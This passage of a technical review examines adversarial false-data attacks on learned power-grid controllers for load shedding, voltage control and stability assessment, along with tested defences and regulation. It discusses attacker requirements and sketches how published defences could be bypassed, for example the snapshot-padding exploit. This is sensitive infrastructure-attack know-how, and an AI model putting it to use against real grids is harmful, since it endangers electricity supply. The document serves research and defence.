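
It is also uncertain whether MPC's loss would be as modest after a fault as it was in routine regulation. MPC for load shedding has to predict whether motors will stall or recover, and it did much worse than the 2019 agent when its motor model was off by 10%. False readings could add to such modelling errors.

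Chung and Zhang also study routine voltage control, on distribution networks. They call conventional methods vulnerable to strategic attacks, but they compare attack methods only on a learned agent, a variant of DQN that makes one decision per hour. With errors of up to 0.1 p.u. in the voltage readings, the agent's reward fell from −7.11 to −23.34 under a one-step gradient-sign attack and to −19.96 under an iterative one. These losses are large, but the comparison doesn't show whether learning makes a controller more vulnerable, because it includes no conventional controller under the same attacks.

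### A learned controller that did better

In one comparison, however, the conventional controllers did worse than the learned one. *DRL2FC* (Dimitropoulos, Syrmakesis and Hatziargyriou, 2024) compares a DQN agent trained for load-frequency control on a simulated grid with MPC, a finely tuned proportional-integral-derivative controller, and a linear-quadratic regulator, which calculates its feedback from a linear model of the grid. The agent performed about as well as these methods when only the demand changed. It also brought the frequency back to normal when false data were added, which the conventional controllers failed to do.

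In one scenario, demand in the first of two areas rose by 0.01 p.u., and the attacker then added a constant error of 0.01 p.u. to the frequency sensor in the second area. A constant error is a particular problem for a controller with an integral term, which keeps adjusting generation until the measured deviation is zero. On a single-area grid, a sensor that reads 0.01 p.u. too high would make such a controller hold the true frequency 0.01 p.u. too low, even though the controller was working as designed.

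The other scenarios used short pulses of false data in the measured power flows between areas, and a steadily growing error in a control signal. None of these errors was computed from the agent's weights or responses. Dimitropoulos and colleagues had also trained the agent in a simulator that included attacks, while the conventional controllers had no equivalent preparation. The agent's advantage may come more from that preparation than from learning itself.

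The agent also gave an attacker few inputs to exploit. It reads only the frequency deviation in each area and the power exchanged with other areas, so small errors are much less likely to add up than in the 2019 load-shedding agent. The result is good evidence that a learned controller need not do worse than a conventional one under simple false data. It does not contradict the losses that Chen and colleagues measured, because their attack searched for the errors that would harm each controller.

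### The comparison that is missing

A direct test would give relays, MPC and a learned load-shedding agent false readings during the same simulated emergencies. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control* compares attacks on three learned agents but includes neither relays nor MPC. Huang and colleagues compared an agent with both, but did not attack any of them. They added 1% random noise in one scenario to make the agent's test more realistic, but do not state whether the relays and MPC received it too, so the comparison is not clearly matched even for ordinary instrument error.

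The missing experiment would have to measure both how much performance each controller loses under attack and how well it still performs, because the controller that loses most may still perform best. Zhang and colleagues reported that, without an attack, their learned controller succeeded in 98.40% of cases on a two-area test system and left an average of 88.54% of the load connected, while the relays succeeded in 0.75% of cases. An attack could hardly make those relays worse, whereas the learned controller could lose most of its successes and still outperform them. The relays' low success rate also suggests that their settings did not suit the test, so a fair experiment should tune them first.

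To compare the controllers fairly, researchers would need to compute a separate attack for each one, with the same limit on the errors and the same choice of readings to falsify. They would also need to test every controller with identical false readings and with random errors of equal size. Identical false readings would not be enough because errors computed against the agent raise some readings and lower others according to the agent's weights. A relay whose reading happened to be lowered would become more likely to shed load, and the relays would look robust only because the errors were not designed to mislead them.

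This could be slow for MPC, because the version that Huang and colleagues used needed 23.73 seconds of computation on average. If each query took that long, estimating the slopes for 110 readings one at a time would take about 44 minutes, and an iterative attack would repeat the estimation at every step. That is feasible offline for a few emergencies, but researchers would need a faster version of MPC to test hundreds.

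The outcome should be measured in physical terms, such as the megawatts cut and the time each bus spent below the recovery standard, because rankings based on reward can mislead. In Chung and Zhang's experiment, the iterative attack reduced the agent's reward less than the one-step attack did, but it caused 5,437 voltage violations, compared with 3,000 under the one-step attack and 650 with no attack.

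Adding a learned agent that reads the voltage at one bus and controls only the load there would help separate the effect of learning from that of central control. If this agent failed at much smaller measurement errors than a relay given the same reading, the learned policy would be at fault. If it did about as well as the relay and only the central agent failed, the central agent's larger number of inputs and shared decision would be the more likely cause.

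## How realistic is such an attack today?

No public source describes a learned load-shedding controller running on a working grid, so an attack has no known target today. If a utility installed one, an attacker would have to alter enough of the measurements, read the true values in time to calculate the false ones, know enough about the agent, and keep the false values physically consistent with one another. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control* simulates such attacks and assumes that the attacker can alter the measurements and read the true values in time. It also tests transfer attacks, which require less knowledge of the agent. It keeps each false value within its own limits but does not otherwise ensure that the values are physically consistent.

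### Six attacks on a stability assessment

The most detailed study of attacker requirements concerns short-term voltage stability assessment, the task on which Ren and colleagues had shown that learned models can be misled. *Understanding Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Smart Grid* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2021) argued that warnings about attacks on image recognition do not automatically apply to power grids. Few people can read the voltage at every transmission bus as it changes, whereas anyone can photograph a road before designing a misleading sticker for it. A longer journal version, *On Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Learning-Based Grid Voltage Stability Assessment*, added a new defence.

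Song and colleagues attacked a network that classifies the grid as stable or unstable after a fault. Its input is 3,900 numbers, the voltages at all 39 buses of the IEEE 39-bus system sampled 100 times a second for one second after the fault clears. The researchers produced 6,536 such records by simulating faults of 0.1 to 0.3 seconds at random buses, trained the network on 4,536 and kept 1,000 for testing. On a separate validation set, the network was right 99.5% of the time, and its only errors were classifying unstable cases as stable.

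Four of the six attacks are input-specific, meaning that the attacker calculates new errors for each record. FGSM uses the gradient in a single step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) uses it iteratively. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that would flip the classification, and Carlini and Wagner's method treats the same search as an optimisation problem. The other two attacks are universal, meaning that the attacker works out errors in advance that should mislead the network about almost any record. Universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) accumulates DeepFool's changes for many records into a single set of errors. Universal adversarial network (UAN) uses a second neural network to turn random numbers into such errors.

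Song and colleagues also tested random errors, a control that the load-shedding experiment lacked. Random errors of up to 0.2 p.u. in every reading lowered the network's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, to 99.3%, while FGSM errors with the same limit lowered it to 45.4%. The random errors came from a wide bell curve, with larger values set to the 0.2 p.u. limit, so about 84% were at the full limit. The two sets of errors were therefore almost equal in size and differed mainly in direction.

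The researchers then limited how many buses the attacker could alter. The table gives results for an attacker who knows the network's weights.

| Attack | Type | Buses altered | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Input-specific | 20 | 45.5% |
| PGD | Input-specific | 20 | 57.6% |
| DeepFool | Input-specific | 35 | 8.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner | Input-specific | 39 | 15.5% |
| UAP | Universal | 25 | 50.0% |
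| UAN | Universal | 20 | 62.8% |

When the attacker altered the voltage records of 15 buses or fewer, no input-specific attack brought the accuracy below 84.2%, and the universal attacks left it above 98%. Song and colleagues concluded, as a rule of thumb, that an attacker has to alter the records of about half the buses.

In the experiment behind that rule, the researchers always altered the first buses in their list, not the most influential ones. There are 635,745,396 ways to choose ten buses out of 39, and a better choice might have misled the network with fewer. However, the rule also assumes very large errors. An error of 0.2 p.u. can make a voltage of 0.70 p.u. look like 0.90 p.u. The researchers tried PGD with budgets of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 p.u. and describe only the two larger ones as effective. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest sufficient change, needed average errors of 0.27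 to 2.12 p.u. when it could alter 25 buses or fewer.

An accuracy near 50% is also ambiguous, because the published accuracies do not separate missed instabilities from false alarms. If half the test cases were unstable, a network that classified every case as stable would score 50% and miss every unstable one, and a network that classified cases at random would score about the same.

### Why universal attacks are more credible

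Song and colleagues judged each attack mainly by how much access to live measurements it needs, because that access has to work at the moment of the emergency. They gave little weight to secrecy about the network and its training data, since both are fixed information that an intruder could eventually obtain.

An input-specific attack demands the most of the attacker, who has to receive the complete one-second record from all the buses, calculate the errors, and substitute the false record before the control centre receives the true one. A universal attack needs no live readings, because the attacker prepares the errors beforehand and adds them to whatever the true values are. Song and colleagues consider a universal attack as credible as classical false data injection against state estimation, which control centres use to calculate the grid's condition from its measurements. In that older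 attack, too, the errors depend on the grid's layout, not its condition at the time.

They also point out that an intruder already inside the control centre would have little reason to craft subtle errors, since changing the assessment's result would be simpler. A realistic attacker could interfere with measurements on their way to the control centre but not with the computers there. Song and colleagues expect even this kind of attack to take considerable investment and skill.

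The ranking of the attacks is persuasive, but it does not give the probability of any of them on a real grid. It places a universal attack level with false data injection in credibility, and both are known mostly from research papers.

### Defences in the same experiments

Song and colleagues first tried adversarial training, which adds attacked records with the correct answers to the training data. They counted a defence as effective if it kept accuracy above 80%. Training on 1,000 PGD records was effective against both universal attacks and every input-specific one except white-box DeepFool, which reduced accuracy to as little as 1.4%. Accuracy on true records was still 98.6%. Training on FGSM records was less useful because it also failed against white-box PGD and white-box UAN.

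They also tested APE-GAN, a second network that tries to remove the errors before the assessment. It failed against both universal attacks, letting through up to 49.5% of the UAP records. Adding it to the PGD-trained network did not stop DeepFool, and in some settings the combination defended against UAP less well than adversarial training alone.

Their own proposal replaces the single network with an ensemble, a group of networks that assess the same record. If the networks disagree strongly, the system flags the record and passes it to a human expert. Otherwise it uses the majority's answer. The researchers compared four ensembles, two of which use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network each time it runs. The table shows how each ensemble handled attacked records when it wrongly flagged no more than 8% of genuine records.

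| Ensemble | Flagged | Not flagged but classified correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 small networks, one per bus, with dropout | 73.8% | 26.2% | 100% |
| One large network with dropout, run 40 times | 11.2% | 80.3% | 91.5% |
| 39 small networks, one per bus, no dropout | 89.6% | 10.3% | 99.9% |
| 40 large networks trained separately | 99.2% | 0.5% | 99.7% |

Song and colleagues recommend the ensemble in the first row, which also runs in less than a millisecond. Its strength probably comes partly from having each small network read a single bus, so that false readings at that bus can change only one vote in 39.

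The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers calculated the attacks against a single network and then tried them on the ensemble. They did not test an attack by someone who knew about the ensemble and looked for errors that would mislead most of its members in the same way.

Handing flagged records to a person is also a poor fit for emergency control. In nearly three-quarters of the successes in the first row, the defence flagged the record rather than giving a correct answer. The recovery standard requires voltage to return to 0.90 p.u. within half a second after a fault clears, and no expert can review a record in that time. A load-shedding scheme with this defence would need an automatic fallback, such as conventional relays, for every flagged case, including false alarms (up to 8%).

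### From 39 buses to four

The load-shedding agents that Wan and colleagues attacked read the voltage at only four buses. An attacker would need to alter two of these readings if half were enough, or four if all were required, compared with about 20 in the stability assessment. By this measure, the load-shedding agents look much easier to attack.

That proportion may not hold for the agent, however. The assessment network takes 3,900 numbers as input and the agent about 70, so errors of a given size have less chance to add up in the agent. A controller could check the load shares in the agent's input against its own record of what it has cut, which would leave the attacker only the voltages to falsify. The agent also chooses a new action every fraction of a second, so misleading it once may achieve little. Wan and colleagues did not report how the damage changed with the number of altered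 buses, although they could measure this by falsifying one bus, then two, and so on.

A controller for a real transmission grid would also read more than four buses, so an attacker would have to reach more places to alter a substantial share of its input. Reading only four buses would weaken the single-bus ensemble too, which would have only four members voting.

By Song and colleagues' criterion, all the published attacks on load shedding are of the less credible type, because Wan and colleagues calculated new errors from the true state at every decision. No known study has tried a universal attack, which uses the same errors at every decision, on a load-shedding agent. The matched errors in the 40-reading example are already universal because the weights are fixed, so the same errors lower the score by 0.07 whatever the true voltages are. A neural network's slopes change from state to state,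 so one set of errors would work better at some moments than at others. A recovery-targeted attack may still suit this approach, because its goal, no shedding, stays the same throughout the emergency. Testing a universal attack on a load-shedding agent is the most useful missing experiment for judging how realistic the threat is.

### Reading and altering in time

Wan and colleagues measured how long each attack took to calculate the errors it adds for one decision. The one-step method took 1 millisecond, the strongest attack (iterative and recovery-targeted) took 3, and the saliency-map methods took 75 to 77. If their agents decide every 100 milliseconds, as the 2019 agent does, the strongest attack uses 3% of the interval, while a saliency-map attack uses about three-quarters, leaving roughly 25 milliseconds for everything else.

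The gradient methods therefore calculate the false readings fast enough for an attack. But the measured times exclude collecting the true readings from several substations and delivering the false ones, which could easily take longer than the calculation on a real grid. Any extra delay might also reveal the attack if the controller checks when its measurements arrive.

The 2019 agent's memory helps the attacker in one respect, because nine of the ten snapshots in its input are already known from earlier decisions. The attacker only has to wait for the latest one before calculating the attack. With the stability assessment, the attacker has to wait for the complete record, because the assessment produces a single result from all of it.

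The same memory constrains an attacker who alters measurements on their way to the controller, because each measurement can be changed only once and then stays in the agent's input for later decisions. The published attacks avoid this constraint. In Wan and colleagues' formulation, the attacker can choose the agent's whole input afresh at every decision, including snapshots the agent has already received.

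Suppose the true voltage at a bus is stuck at 0.85 p.u., an attacker can shift each reading by at most 0.01 p.u., and the agent judges recovery by the difference between the two latest readings. An attacker who can rewrite both readings can show 0.84 followed by 0.86 at every decision, so the voltage always seems to be rising by 0.02. An attacker who can alter only new readings can create that rise at one decision but not at the next, because the older reading is then already 0.86 and the newer one cannot go higher.

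The published results may overstate what such an attacker could do. To reproduce them exactly, the attacker would need access to the controller's stored data, and someone with that much access could probably change the controller's commands directly.

### Knowing the agent

Keeping the assessment network's weights secret protected it from transfer attacks about as poorly as it protected the load-shedding agents. Song and colleagues trained a second network, calculated errors against it and applied them to the first. FGSM on 20 buses reduced the first network's accuracy to 56.7%, compared with 45.5% when the attacker knew the weights, and the universal attacks worked about as well as they did with known weights. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner method did not transfer because their errors fitted the second network too closely. The first network's accuracy under these attacks was 84.9% and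 99.6%, respectively.

The second network, however, had the same structure and training data as the first. An outsider would have to imitate an agent trained on a utility's own grid model, and utilities guard those models. *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023), the final report of a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory project, mentions non-disclosure agreements with PacifiCorp, the utility that supplied the data. The laboratory published its training code, so the method is easy to learn, but the knowledge of the grid that both transfer experiments assumed is still hard to get.

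An attacker without a copy of the weights can also query the controller, as Chen and colleagues did to attack MPC and two learned voltage controllers. In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021), they note that the estimated slopes only need the right signs. This reduces the number or quality of the queries needed, but the attacker still needs a controller to query. A working load-shedding agent produces one output every 0.1 seconds, based on the state of the real grid. Even one query for each of the 2019 agent's 110 inputs would take 11 seconds, by which time the emergency would be over. Querying is therefore practical only on a copy of the controller, which still requires inside access.

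### Keeping the false values consistent

Control centres collect more measurements than they strictly need, which lets them check the readings against each other. In the simplest version, described in *ConAML* (2020), the measurements z follow from the state of the grid x through a matrix H that represents its layout:

z = Hx + e

Here e is the measurement error. State estimation finds the state x̂ that best fits the measurements, then computes the residual, z − Hx̂. A large residual means the readings are inconsistent, and the control centre discards the worst of them.

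In 2009, Liu and colleagues showed how false data can pass this check. If the attacker adds errors of the form a = Hc, where c is any change in the state, the measurements become

z + a = H(x + c) + e

These are the readings that the grid would produce in the state x + c, so the residual stays the same and the estimate is wrong by c. For example, if two meters measure the same power flow of 100 MW, the readings conflict when only one shows 110, but they agree when both wrongly show 110. The formula for a contains H and c but not x, so Song and colleagues class this attack as universal.

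Errors chosen to change an agent's actions may not be consistent with the measurement matrix H. If they match the signs of the agent's weights, they raise some voltage readings and lower others without regard to H. For example, a line connects buses 7 and 8 of the 39-bus system. If the attacker raises one bus's voltage reading and lowers the other's, the readings imply a different flow of reactive power along the line, which the line's meters would contradict. The attacker then has to falsify those meters too, or use only the smaller set of errors that are consistent with H. Either choice makes the attack harder, and no one has measured how much less it would disrupt load shedding as a result.

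Zeng and colleagues used false readings to steer agents' decisions towards a chosen target while evading the bad-data check. The agents were performing security-constrained optimal power flow, a slower task than emergency load shedding. The method builds the non-linear physical constraints into the construction of the false readings, so the search for them becomes unconstrained. Tested on the winning agents from three Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, held in 2019 and 2020, the attack had severe effects on the simulated grid.

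That is good evidence that physical consistency alone does not make learned grid controllers safe, but it is less informative about emergencies. Agents in those competitions act every five minutes of simulated time, so the attacker has far longer to search than the 0.1 seconds between load-shedding decisions. The grid there is also close to a steady state, whereas voltages change quickly in the second after a fault.

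Other work reduces what an attacker needs to know, although it targets detectors and state estimation, not controllers. ConAML builds false measurements meant to pass both the residual check and a machine-learning detector. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) does not need the matrix H and instead learns approximate relationships from past measurements at a limited set of sensors. It compares eight families of attack against ten detectors and finds that competing methods tend to either escape detection or distort the estimate substantially, but not both. Its own method balances the two better but still faces a trade-off between stealth and damage.

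A consistency check protects an agent only if it screens the readings before the agent receives them. Conventional state estimation runs every few seconds or minutes, too slowly for an agent that decides every 0.1 seconds. The HADREC project connected its controller to a linear state estimator, a faster type that works from synchronized measurements, and tested the controller on the estimator's output. An attacker would have to meet the fourth requirement if a utility used this arrangement, but not if it fed raw voltages to the agent.

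### Has anyone put a learned emergency controller into service?

No public source describes deep reinforcement learning controlling emergency load shedding, generator tripping or dynamic braking on a live grid. Published work by utilities and their research partners goes no further than tests with real data. However, utilities rarely publish the details of their protection schemes, so an unreported trial is possible.

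The HADREC project came closest to real-world use in the United States. It ran from August 2019 to November 2022 with funding from the Department of Energy, and its partners included Google, PacifiCorp and the software company V&R Energy. The team trained agents on a synthetic 2,000-bus model of Texas and then on a model of a real system with about 20,000 buses. Using PacifiCorp's models and data, it reported improvements over current industrial practice of about 20% in response time and 70% in the amount of generation disconnected. The emergencies were simulated, although the model and data were real and PNNL describes the work as a demonstration "with a real-world large transmission system".

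The project's stated aim was to provide control actions to system operators and cut emergency response time from minutes to seconds. PNNL (2019) had already presented the underlying algorithm as decision support. Such a tool leaves the final decision to an operator, who might notice that a recommendation makes no sense but may be looking at the same false readings. The team also built a hybrid scheme that can switch from the learned controller to fixed rules, and tested it on 110 starting conditions of the Texas model.

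Chinese grid companies have reached a similar stage. In *Policy generation method for power system stability control* (2025), Gao, Xu and colleagues at China Southern Power Grid and the equipment maker NR Electric trained an agent to disconnect generators after a fault. They tested it on the 39-bus system and on a model of an actual grid with 245 buses, where a decision took 17.2 milliseconds. In one simulated case, a 0.2-second fault would have driven several generators out of step, and the agent prevented this by removing 250 MW from three of them. The paper reports no live operation.

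Gao and colleagues' agent works under fixed safety rules. It may not act before the fault clears, it may disconnect only generators that are accelerating faster than a set threshold, and the remaining generation must cover at least 98% of demand. The last rule would limit the harm if a false reading caused too many generators to be disconnected. But the acceleration rule could add to the harm, because a falsely low acceleration reading would block a necessary disconnection even if the agent chose it. The study did not test false readings.

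Zeng and colleagues refer to several trials worldwide of deep reinforcement learning in power systems, but the reference covers grid operation in general. Industry surveys are consistent with machine learning being used to advise operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, says that such systems can give its operators real-time insights and recommendations. IEEE PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, from an engineering committee on relays and control, lists early detection of long-term voltage instability, which develops over minutes, among emerging applications. Detection does not include acting on the instability. From 2022 to 2024, a working group of CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, studied the effect of machine learning on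 network operation. Its concerns included data overload and the mental load on operators.

### Rules and official guidance

Official guidance does not ban learned load-shedding controllers, and no rule addresses them by name. The most relevant guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 3 December 2025 with partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, including the grid's. The guidance does not bind utilities.

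The dangers CISA lists for AI in such systems include models that drift away from the process they represent and AI that bypasses safety procedures. CISA also calls for clear procedures that keep a human in the loop. This is straightforward for a tool that advises operators, but in under-voltage load shedding a person can't respond quickly enough to approve each cut. A utility could still follow the principle by having people set limits in advance on how much load the agent may cut and when relays take over.

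In North America, NERC has released a white paper on artificial intelligence and machine learning in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association, it describes a surge of research and commercial products as running the grid becomes more complex. The white paper is not binding, but NERC's reliability standards are, and they already cover part of the matter without mentioning AI. Since NERC's definition of under-voltage load-shedding programmes excludes centrally controlled schemes, a central agent would count as a remedial action scheme, an automatic system that responds to set grid conditions. Under the standard PRC-012-2, in force since January 2021, the regional reliability coordinator must review such a scheme before it enters service.

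The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, comes closest to addressing adversarial attacks. It entered into force in August 2024 and treats AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the supply of electricity, as a load-shedding agent probably would be. Providers of high-risk systems will have to take measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new date for uses such as electricity supply is 2 December 2027.

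## Which defences have been tested, and what do they stop?

Only two defences are known to have been tested on load-shedding agents that receive false readings. Both greatly reduced the damage, but only against attacks that were not designed to overcome them. Other defences have worked on related grid tasks or have improved load-shedding agents that received accurate readings.

### Replacing the newest readings

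Both tested defences come from Wan, Zeng and Sun's *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control*. They reasoned that an attacker will mostly change the newest snapshot, because it has the most influence on the agent's decision. The older snapshots, recorded a fraction of a second earlier, should therefore be more accurate.

Before each decision, the defence operates with probability p. When it does, it calculates the Euclidean distance between the newest snapshot and each older one in the agent's input, and selects the older snapshot furthest from the newest. The padding version overwrites the newest snapshot with a copy of the selected one. The swapping version exchanges the two, so the suspect readings stay in the input but in an older position.

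Choosing the most distant snapshot can help when the attacker has altered several readings. Suppose the true voltage has been 0.85 p.u. for the last second, and the attacker has raised the newest reading to 0.91 and some older ones by less. A snapshot close to 0.91 is then probably false too, while the most distant one, at 0.85, is accurate.

The table gives the results for the SAC agent under the five recovery-targeted attacks.

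| Attack | Bad recovery, no defence | Bad recovery, padding | Bad recovery, swapping | Reward, padding | Reward, swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 0.269 | 0.007 | 0.143 | −5,409 | −11,904 |
| Iterative | 0.394 | 0.159 | 0.032 | −8,709 | −2,779 |
| Iterative with momentum | 0.369 | 0.132 | 0.145 | −6,627 | −10,273 |
| Saliency map | 0.362 | 0.082 | 0.176 | −2,595 | −10,297 |
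| Saliency map with momentum | 0.361 | 0.083 | 0.177 | −2,648 | −11,742 |

Padding did better than swapping against four of the five attacks. Swapping did better against the iterative attack, which was the most damaging one on an undefended agent. It cut the bad recovery ratio for that attack from 0.394 to 0.032. However, the attack was also about a quarter smaller in that test, changing the readings by 0.044 on average compared with 0.060 without a defence, which may explain some of the improvement.

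The defences were better at restoring voltage than at preventing unnecessary load shedding. Under the one-step attack, padding brought the bad recovery ratio back to its usual 0.007, but the agent still lost more than twice as many points as it does without an attack, probably because it shed load needlessly. The agent also lost points under the five conventional attacks, which barely affected voltage. Swapping did better than padding against all five, but the rewards were still between −3,975 and −7,024, compared with −2,415 for a defended agent that was not under attack.

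Without an attack, each defence lowered the reward from −2,301 to −2,415, about 5%, and left the bad recovery ratio unchanged. The two scores agree to two decimal places, which is odd because padding and swapping give the agent different inputs. Either the difference in inputs never affected a load-shedding decision, or one of the scores was copied by mistake.

Wan and colleagues also varied p, and found that the attacks grew weaker as the defence operated more often. They report that padding brings the bad recovery ratio below 5% when it operates at every decision (p = 1). The table does not state p, but four of its five padding results are above 5%, so they probably come from a lower value. The 5% loss of reward comes from the same table, so padding at every decision could reduce the reward further.

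Padding also improved the agents' rewards under transferred attacks, by a factor of about 7.76 for DQN and 3.81 for PPO. In the episodes whose voltage the paper plots, the defended agents met the recovery standard throughout.

### Could an attacker get round them?

None of these attacks took the defence into account. Wan and colleagues argue that knowing about the defence would not help an attacker much. They reason that an attacker who spread the changes more evenly over all the snapshots would have less effect on the agent, and one who concentrated on an older snapshot might not affect the defence at all. They add that the random element in p makes the defence hard to bypass, but they did not test any of these claims.

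The argument about older snapshots looks weak. Suppose the true voltage has been steady at 0.85 p.u. for the last second, and the attacker raises one older snapshot to 0.91. That snapshot now differs most from the newest one, so the defence moves it into the newest position. The agent then treats 0.91 as the present voltage, although the newest measurement was accurate.

An attacker who can alter readings only as they arrive could exploit the same rule. If the attacker falsifies one snapshot, padding removes it from the newest position at that decision. At the next decision, the newest snapshot is accurate and the false one is the most distant, so the defence puts the false one back in the newest position. With ten snapshots in the input and p = 1, this would happen at nine decisions in a row, or for 0.9 seconds. Without the defence, the false snapshot would be in the newest position for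 only one decision.

The gradient-sign attacks can also be adapted. They match each error to the slope of the agent's response at that position in the input. Moving a snapshot breaks the match, which may be a large part of why the defences work. An attacker who knows the rule for moving snapshots could instead calculate the errors for the rearranged input. With ten snapshots, only the nine older ones can move into the newest position, so the attacker could run the calculation once for each. The iterative attack needed 3 milliseconds, so nine runs would take about 27 milliseconds, well within a decision interval of 100 milliseconds.

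The random element would hinder an attacker who knew about the defence, because the same errors would have to work with and without the rearrangement. But the defence is random only when p is below 1, and the best results against the published attacks came at p = 1. Until someone tests these defences against an attack designed for them, the table shows only how well they work against an attacker who does not know about them.

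### The first second after a fault

The defences may also fail without an attack, because they assume that voltage changes little from one snapshot to the next. This is true in normal operation, but not when a fault occurs. The possible failure is an inference from that assumption, not a published result.

Suppose the voltages at all four monitored buses were 1.00 p.u. before a fault and are 0.85 after it clears. The distance from the newest snapshot to a pre-fault snapshot is √(4 × 0.15²), or 0.30, while the distance to another post-fault snapshot is close to zero. The defence therefore selects a pre-fault snapshot and presents it as the newest. If the input covers ten snapshots, this can continue for nine decisions. The recovery standard requires 0.90 p.u. after half a second, so the defence could cause the agent to miss that deadline.

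A snapshot taken during the fault would have the opposite effect. If it shows 0.40 p.u. at each bus, its distance from the newest snapshot is 0.90, and the defence selects it instead. The agent then receives a voltage far lower than the true one and may shed too much load.

The flaw seems not to have been serious in practice, since the bad recovery ratio stayed at 0.007 in the test without an attack. The agent still receives the other recent snapshots, which show the low voltage, and the defence may have operated at only some decisions. A clearer test would set p to 1, leave the readings accurate, and record when the agent first cuts load after each fault, with and without the defence.

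### Training the agent on attacks

Adversarial training changes the agent instead of its input. During training, researchers use the agent's current weights to compute false readings, which they mix with accurate ones. They recompute the false readings as the weights change, so the agent keeps training on errors that exploit its latest weaknesses. They hope it learns to make decisions that remain good when the readings are slightly wrong.

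No known study has trained an under-voltage load-shedding agent against adversarial attacks. The nearest recent evidence comes from Chung and Zhang, who studied hourly voltage control in a simulated distribution network with 123 buses and 20 solar installations. Their agent sets inverters, capacitors, tap changers and batteries. Training lasted 9,000 simulated days. The agent received accurate readings for the first 1,000 days because strong attacks at the start had made training unstable. After that, the attack was active with a probability of one half. It could change each voltage reading by up to 0.1 p.u. to steer the agent towards the action with the lowest estimated value.

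The attack enters through DQN's rule for comparing two successive moments:

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ·max Q(s′_adv, a′)

Here s′_adv is the next state as the attacker presents it. The researchers trained one agent with a one-step attack (FGSM) and another with an iterative attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), and tested both agents on both attacks over 50 simulated days.

| Attack used in training | Reward, no attack | Reward under FGSM | Reward under PGD | Voltage violations under FGSM | Voltage violations under PGD |
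|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| FGSM | −6.88 | −9.43 | −10.35 | 0 | 257 |
| PGD | −6.73 | −9.16 | −8.49 | 0 | 0 |

Training on the iterative attack removed every violation under both attacks. Training on the one-step attack left 257 violations under the iterative attack, so the strength of the attack used in training matters. Song and colleagues found something similar when they trained a stability assessment model on attacked records. The more robust agents also did slightly better without an attack, which Chung and Zhang attribute to the wider range of conditions in their training. However, the ordinary agent caused 650 violations even with accurate readings, so this baseline may have been poorly trained, and part of the improvement may have little to do with attacks.

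The researchers used the same limit of 0.1 p.u. in training and testing, so the results do not show what happens when an attacker exceeds it. The training rule also departs from the state-adversarial framework, in which the agent chooses an action based on the false state but the true state determines the consequences. The formula above uses the false state both to choose the action and to estimate its value. The agent did well in the tests, but the method does not guarantee a minimum level of performance.

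Adversarial training may help less in load shedding than in voltage control. The attack on the voltage-control agent changed only the voltages in its input, so the agent could still rely on the previous equipment settings, the charge of the batteries and the daily pattern of demand. Apart from voltages, a load-shedding agent has only the shares of load still connected, which do not show whether a fault has just occurred.

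With errors of up to 0.1 p.u., true voltages of 0.85 and 0.95 can both appear as 0.90, so training can only change which mistake the agent makes. Because the 2019 reward penalises a failed recovery heavily, the agent would probably learn to shed load in both cases, making needless cuts instead of missing necessary ones. With errors of up to 0.01 p.u., far fewer cases overlap and training could help more.

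The extra computation needed to run attacks during training should not be an obstacle. Running a 3-millisecond attack at half of the 2019 agent's 1.2 million training decisions would add about half an hour to its 21 hours of training.

Pan and colleagues attacked competition-winning grid agents and proposed adversarial training to defend them. Other methods try to make an agent's decisions less sensitive to false readings. *RobustZero* adds training to MuZero, which plans using a learned model of its task, so that the agent behaves consistently before and after its input changes.

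*Adversarially Robust Reinforcement Learning for Energy Management in Microgrids with Voltage Regulation* (2026) proposes a controller that considers a range of true states that could have produced the readings it receives. It gives more weight to the states in which an attacker would have gained most by producing those readings. In simulation, it kept voltage within limits better than ordinary PPO did. But the test used random errors of up to 0.05, drawn independently at each step, although the paper calls them adversarial. The result is therefore evidence of resistance to noise, but it provides little evidence about computed attacks.

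### Building safety into the reward

Safe reinforcement learning methods treat certain limits as requirements during training, rather than as one penalty among several. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have applied two of these methods to load shedding, with controllers that received accurate readings.

Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, define a safety function f that is positive when every voltage meets the recovery standard and negative when one falls short. From 1.5 seconds after the fault clears, it is

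f = 0.275² − max (Vᵢ − 1.225)²

where the maximum is over the monitored buses. This is positive only if every voltage lies between 0.95 and 1.5 p.u. Training then maximises r + λ·f, in which r is the 2019 reward and λ is a weight. After each round of training, the algorithm doubles λ if any simulated emergency broke the limits and halves it if none did.

The upper limit of 1.5 p.u. is too high to give useful protection against overvoltage, since Spanish voltages had reached only about 1.09 p.u. when the 2025 cascade was under way. The function also peaks at 1.225 p.u., so it rewards the agent for raising voltage above the required level, at least while λ is large.

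The other method replaces the adjustable weight with a barrier function, a penalty that grows without limit as voltage approaches the required minimum. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*, use

B = Σ 1/(Vᵢ − V_min)²

R = r − c₄·B

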